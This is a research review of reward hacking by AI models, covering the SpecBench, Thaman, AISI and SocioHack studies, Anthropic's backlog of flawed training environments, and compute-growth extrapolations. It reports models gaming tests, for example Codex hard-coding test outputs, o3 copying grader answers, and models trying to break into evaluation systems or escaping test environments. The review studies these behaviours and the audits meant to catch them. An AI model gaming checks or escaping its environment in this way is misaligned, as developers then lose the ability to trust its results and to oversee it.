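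A model's rate for one kind of exploit was also a poor predictor of its rate for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's private instructions, but it exploited bugs in the game's code in 36% of trials. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of trials and exploited the bugs in 28%.

### SpecBench: exploitation or incompetence?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that stronger models exploit less. The researchers asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the task description also required. The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

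All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates.

But a program can have a large gap between its visible and hidden test scores without exploiting anything. In a typical case, an agent building a database wrote separate code for each type of query. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking. A programmer who understood each feature but could not design the whole system would produce the same result. Failures like this were far more common than deliberate exploits, and weaker models had more of these failures, so the trend probably reflects competence more than willingness to cheat.

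Incompetence does not explain the whole gap, however. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points when the researchers added visible tests that combined features, so the agents could evidently do much of the missing work once the tests rewarded it. On a task to build a C compiler, though, similar tests widened the gap by 25 points, perhaps because the agents struggled to meet many conflicting demands at once.

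The clearest exploit came from one of the stronger agents, OpenAI's Codex. For the compiler task, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search algorithm kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

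The gap persisted as agents made more attempts, and the worst cases often grew worse. The researchers also compared a search method that branched into several versions of a program with two methods that refined a single version. With branching, Codex got its best hidden-test results, but OpenCode, another coding agent, had its largest gap. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

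### Training models of different sizes

Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of size, because developers also do other things differently. Two studies avoided this problem by training several sizes of one model family on the same flawed rewards. Neither study involved a software bug, so they provide only indirect evidence about environment exploits.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. A better reward also compared keywords with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged what share of the trained models' responses were reward hacking:

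| Parameters | Reward for form only | Reward that also checks keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less with both rewards, whereas Pan and colleagues found the opposite for several of their flawed rewards in simulators. With the weaker reward, nearly all of the improvement came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Greater size reduced the damage from this reward but did not make it safe to optimize, since 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

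The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, but stayed between 67% and 68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO. Testing only one algorithm could therefore have suggested either that larger models hack much less or that size hardly matters.

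In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. A language model graded each answer against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the points for which a model had newly begun to receive credit and judged whether it deserved that credit.

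With GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, all three checkers rejected about 39% of the new credit early in training. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points for each of the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With a much more accurate grader, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Within this fairly narrow range of sizes, the quality of the grader therefore mattered much more than the size of the model.

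The two studies used different measures, which helps reconcile their results. Yao and colleagues measured the share of all responses that were hacks, while Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of new credit that was undeserved. Suppose a small model gains credit for 1,000 new points, 390 undeserved, and a large model that already answered well gains only 500, with 195 undeserved. The rate is 39% for both, but the large model has picked up half as many exploits.

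### Two sibling models

A model's tendency to exploit its environment may depend more on how it was trained than on its size. Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks that involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing files. Each task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a folder of information meant for the grader and copied the answers from there in two steps.

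The comparison of most interest is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek developed V3 further mainly by training it on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, with similar gaps on all four types of task. Some results from the wider comparison were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
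|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks than V3, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain an exploit rate more than 20 times as high. But comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 was also trained on examples, which may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, and R1-Zero was not. Reinforcement learning might have created R1-Zero's tendency to exploit or failed to remove one that already existed. Thaman makes a similar point and treats the result as strong evidence about the two training processes as a whole.

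Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved about the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard ones. A capable model can therefore have a low tendency to exploit its environment, at least on tasks it can solve honestly.

All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often. These tasks offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. For models that never exploited the easier tasks, the individual increases were too small to be reliable, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

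Exploitation may not decline as models become more capable, because developers also give them harder tasks. On a fixed set of tasks, better models should need shortcuts less, but harder tasks may keep them close to the point where shortcuts become attractive.

The models apparently did not need most of their exploits to solve the tasks. When Thaman blocked the easy shortcuts, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

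### The task can matter more than the model

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks in September 2026. Eighteen tasks required the agent to produce a specific working program, such as a fast *kernel* (a small routine for a heavy calculation). The other 20 were open-ended; for example, the agent might design an experiment, run it and report the results. Each model attempted each task once, and the instructions neither suggested nor forbade exploits.

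The 17 models produced 105 exploits, and each model exploited at least three tasks. The exploit rate was 30.5% on the open-ended tasks and 2.9% on the others, and the type of task explained much more of the variation than the model did. On a task that required evidence of a model's quality, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. On another, agents trained a text classifier on the test answers.

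An agent that runs its own evaluation can easily find an exploit, so differences in the ability to find one should matter less. In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of an exploit, it typically appeared late, 71% of the way through. In about half of these runs, it appeared after the agent had come across something such as exposed test answers.

A benchmark's choice of tasks can therefore hide or create a trend. At this study's average rates, the same models would have an exploit rate of about 17% on a benchmark split evenly between the two types of task, but about 6% on one where only a tenth of the tasks are open-ended.

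How a model compares with others can depend heavily on the test, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that, on METR's coding tasks, the model broke rules or used loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. But it did not stand out in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which asks models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives its cheating rate there as 12.6% over 475 runs, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

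With 475 runs per model, differences of one or two points between the OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to training. AISI counted any attempt to go outside the task's limits, successful or not, so the rates reflect how often models try more than how often they succeed. Some of these attempts may come from misunderstanding the limits, because the models often described their rule-breaking as allowed when asked about it.

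Two other comparisons that Rogero reviews also suggest that training affects how much a model exploits its environment. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploit more, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, with Claude models as the exception. If capability alone drove exploitation, we would not expect each exception to be a single developer's models.

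### Low average rates and rare severe cases

By late 2026, some of the most capable models had very low exploit rates. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates above 10%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

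These figures are good evidence that highly capable models need not have high exploit rates. They do not show that capability lowers the rate, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models harder against cheating. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that the two companies' models took the top seven places. Comparing stronger and weaker models from one developer, trained in the same way, would better isolate the effect of capability.

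SecurityBuzz's *AI Models Keep Breaking Their Own Rules* reported that two OpenAI models left a test environment in July 2026 to get the answers to a benchmark.

Training may have improved since then, but a model with a low average exploit rate can also produce severe incidents. Suppose a model exploits 0.8% of its tasks, and one exploit in 10,000 is severe. A test with 1,000 runs would find about eight exploits and almost certainly no severe one. Over ten million tasks, the same model would produce about 80,000 exploits, eight of them severe. If a test of 1,000 runs finds no severe exploits, the 95% upper limit on the severe-exploit rate is still about 0.3%, or 30,000 severe cases in ten million tasks.

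Severe cases may also cluster in situations that benchmarks rarely include. AISI describes a test it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. The attempt failed and did no damage. An average over solvable tasks would miss this behavior, which fits Thaman's finding that models exploit more when honest work is harder.

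An exploit rate also counts every exploit equally, whether a model reads a stray file or attacks another computer. A stronger model that rarely cheats may do far more damage than a weak one that tries to cheat constantly but never manages anything worse than editing a test. If the exploit rate falls from 10% to 1% while the average damage per exploit grows a hundredfold, the expected damage per task rises tenfold. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse as models improve, even if they cheat no more often.

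## What growing training compute implies for exploit discovery

Developers will have much more compute to search with over the next few years, but estimates of the increase depend on what one counts. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

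That figure covers new chips for every owner and every use. Epoch AI has also estimated the growth of the world's total stock of AI compute and of OpenAI's share of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* added the capacity to run AI agents, and Epoch AI compared the compute spending of two developers:

| What the figure measures | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× a year |
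| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | 3× |
| World capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6× |
| OpenAI's computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | about 4× a year |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4× a year |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3× a year |

Of these figures, the capacity to run agents is the closest to search, because it limits how many rollouts developers can run. But none of the figures isolates reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows how much compute goes to other work. Compute for reinforcement learning may also have grown unusually fast for a while. According to Epoch AI, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace of scaling it for only one or two years.

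Most public figures for reinforcement learning itself describe single models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for one model and $0.9 million for another. That money paid for rollouts, grading and network updates, so more compute does not always mean more search. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, points out that under a fixed budget, a larger model leaves less for rollouts or updates. If a developer spends 2.5 times as much on a model that costs 2.5 times as much to run, the number of rollouts stays the same.

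The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning may rise too. In experiments with a model of only 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. If large models behave the same way, compute for reinforcement learning should grow faster than total compute.

The number of training environments is also growing. Xiaomi trained a coding agent on about 120,000 environments, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an automated method meant to produce millions. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, and a news report that Anthropic had discussed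 spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. These figures describe different companies at single points in time, so they do not give a growth rate.

### An illustrative extrapolation

Suppose that search in each environment grows 2.5-fold a year, which is 0.4 of a tenfold increase. Suppose also that each tenfold increase finds one more exploit, as on the ten-bug list and roughly as in the fuzzing data. A developer would then find 0.4 new exploits per environment a year, or 4,000 across 10,000 environments. If discovery instead grows as the square root of search, the number found rises by about 58% a year. Starting from three known exploits per environment, the two rules soon diverge:

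| Years | Search, relative to today | Exploits found, one more per tenfold | Exploits found, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 98 | 5.0 | 29.6 |

The number of exploits depends much more on the shape of the curve than on the exact growth rate. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year, the first rule would still give only 6.3 exploits after five years. Neither rule comes from measurements of training environments, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

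The calculation also assumes that all the extra compute goes into the same environments. A developer could instead keep the search in each environment constant and build 2.5 times as many environments. With three exploits in each, the 15,000 new environments would add 45,000 exploits, while searching the old ones harder would add 4,000. Environments often share templates and graders, so many of the 45,000 might be copies of a few flaws, and one repair could remove thousands. But the example suggests that the number of environments could matter more than the depth of search in each.

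### What would break the calculation

The extrapolation treats each bug's probability as fixed, but a model that reasons about its environment can be much more likely to find a rare exploit. If a new model were 100 times as likely to find each bug on the list, the effect would equal a hundredfold increase in search, or five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Random variation in a policy's actions would almost never produce such an escape, however many rollouts it had.

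The way developers choose tasks may also favor exploits. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. These thresholds keep training on tasks where honest successes are fairly scarce, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold only on hard problems. A task with no honest solution could even meet the minimum if a model passed it once by exploiting the grader.

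Repairs reduce the number of open exploits. Under the one-per-tenfold rule, a developer who fixed 0.4 exploits per environment each year would keep that number constant. Whether this is realistic depends on whether a repair removes the flaw or the search just finds a variation on it.

### Patching loopholes and searching again

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by having a model search for loopholes, patching the ones it found, and having it search again. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated systems of rules. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations by removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and planted loopholes in the other 40. The loopholes are flaws in written rules, not software bugs, but a successful plan resembles an environment exploit because it scores well within the rules while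 defeating their purpose.

Each round works as follows:

1. **Write plans.** The policy, a language model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules, the scoring method and all the patches so far. It then writes a group of plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. **Score them.** A second language model translates each plan into actions from a list that the policy cannot see, works out their effects and calculates a score.
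3. **Reward the best.** A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank in their group, with a bonus for beating the best score from earlier rounds. A version of GRPO then updates the policy.
4. **Patch.** The system writes a new rule against each successful loophole and adds it to the next prompt.

The researchers gave three other searches the same number of rollouts. On the real regulations, these were the average shares of removed amendments that matched a loophole each search had found:

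| Search | Amendments matched |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% |
| Sampling once from the untrained model, without patches | 53.75% |
| Evolutionary search, with a language model mutating and combining candidates | 53.44% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% |

Training therefore added only about 7.5 percentage points to what the untrained model could already find. These loopholes were also publicly known, so the model may have read about many of them before the experiment. On the planted loopholes, reinforcement learning had no clear advantage. It roughly tied with evolutionary search on one set (52% each) and did worse than plain sampling on the other (52% against 61%).

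Liu and colleagues then extended five of the real cases from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. In the drug patent and credit card cases, the policy adapted its plans to the wording of each patch while using the same underlying exploit, so the growing count probably overstates the number of separate flaws. A better patch might have closed several loopholes at once.

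Software can be easier to repair than a regulation. If a developer fixes a wall that agents could walk through, rewording won't get them through it again. A patch that only stops a language-model judge from accepting one junk answer is more like SocioHack's patches, and such a patch barely delayed exploitation in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

Other defenses mostly delayed discovery. Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 postponed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the policy eventually found. On three high-stakes cases, making the policy's writing less random lowered the share of amendments matched from 70% to 57%, but also narrowed the search.

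The policy's skill also transferred to new rules. After training only on real regulations, its best version beat policies trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points. Choosing the best version inflates this margin, but the result suggests that training on one set of environments can make exploits more likely in others. Extrapolating for each environment separately would miss this effect.

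### What Anthropic said about loopholes outpacing fixes

*SimHack* refers to reports that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Its source, Anthropic's post of August 31, 2026, describes a problem at one company. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment that the automated review flagged, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

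The post cites the pace of building and the need for human review as causes. It does not claim that extra compute exposed more flaws in existing environments, and it gives no count of flaws found and fixed over time. So it supports the extrapolation's claim about new environments more than its claim about deeper search.

The backlog also led Anthropic to freeze changes to its production environments for about a month in April, rebuild the software behind them and require every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in production for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back into use only after fixing them. Some flaws still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

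Anthropic also tested what can happen without such filtering. It trained a model on 80 real environments, all of which had allowed reward hacking or looked vulnerable to it. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. This setup is much more extreme than a normal training run, in which only a few environments are flawed, so the experiment does not show how many missed flaws would lead to similar behavior in a normal run.

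In a later statement about its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It gave this as a general judgment and did not say whether the difficulty comes from more exploits, subtler ones or the growing number of environments.

### Will developers find the flaws first?

On the pessimistic reading, compute exposes flaws faster than people can review them. Suppose a company builds 12,000 environments in a year, 10% of them have a flaw, and its staff can repair 1,200, which is just enough. If production then grows 2.5-fold a year and repair capacity grows 50% a year, the company has 1,200 unrepaired environments after one more year and 6,000 after two. Barber and Denain's interviewees described similar pressure, naming quality control as the main obstacle to building more environments. One founder said it takes "many many iterations"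 to check a grader against reward hacking.

A theoretical argument also supports pessimism. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They acknowledge that most reward hacking so far has been harmless and that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. Each such fix supplies a little of the needed information. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, so it does not indicate how soon these fixes would stop working for real systems. They also find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can produce good results.

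More training compute may help developers catch exploits, because a developer needs to see an exploit only once, while a policy may need hundreds of rewards to learn it. Suppose an exploit appears in one rollout in 10,000 and always earns reward. An audit of 30,000 rollouts has a 95% chance of finding it. If a policy needs 500 rewards, and its rate of exploitation rises during training as it did for Lyu and colleagues, learning the exploit would take roughly 2 to 4 million rollouts. The audit would need about 1% as many. With more compute, developers could audit more environments and repeat the audits on saved versions of the policy to catch exploits that the starting model could not find.

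Recognizing the exploit may be the harder part. If 20% of the audited rollouts pass honestly, a monitor has to pick out about three exploits from 6,000 honest passes. If it wrongly flags 1% of the honest passes, it will raise 60 false alarms, so even if it catches every exploit, about 95% of its flags will be false. Reviewers could then easily start dismissing correct warnings, as some did at Anthropic. Asking the policy to judge its own plans would not solve the problem, since SocioHack's policies identified only 37% of their loopholes as exploitative.

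Forecasts could help reviewers decide which training problems to check first. *SimHack* ranks training problems by how strongly an exploit on one encourages exploits on others. The problem orderings that nearly doubled the time before exploitation began also raised honest accuracy during that period by 4.7%. But if training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, that growth would cancel the delay in about nine months, so the delay mainly gives more time for repairs.

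Anthropic's 10% is a rough baseline for deciding between the two readings. If newer models audited the environments that passed review in 2026 and kept finding flaws at a similar rate, that would support the pessimistic reading, especially if repairs were also taking longer. If the rate fell even as the auditors got stronger, and developers found most exploits in audits before any policy had learned them, that would support the optimistic reading.

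A falling rate could also mean that the auditors were missing more. Developers could check this by running two independent audits and comparing the results. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the standard estimate is 100 × 80 / 40, or 200 flaws in total. The audits would have found 140 of them and missed about 60. The true number missed would probably be higher, because two audits tend to find the same easy flaws.
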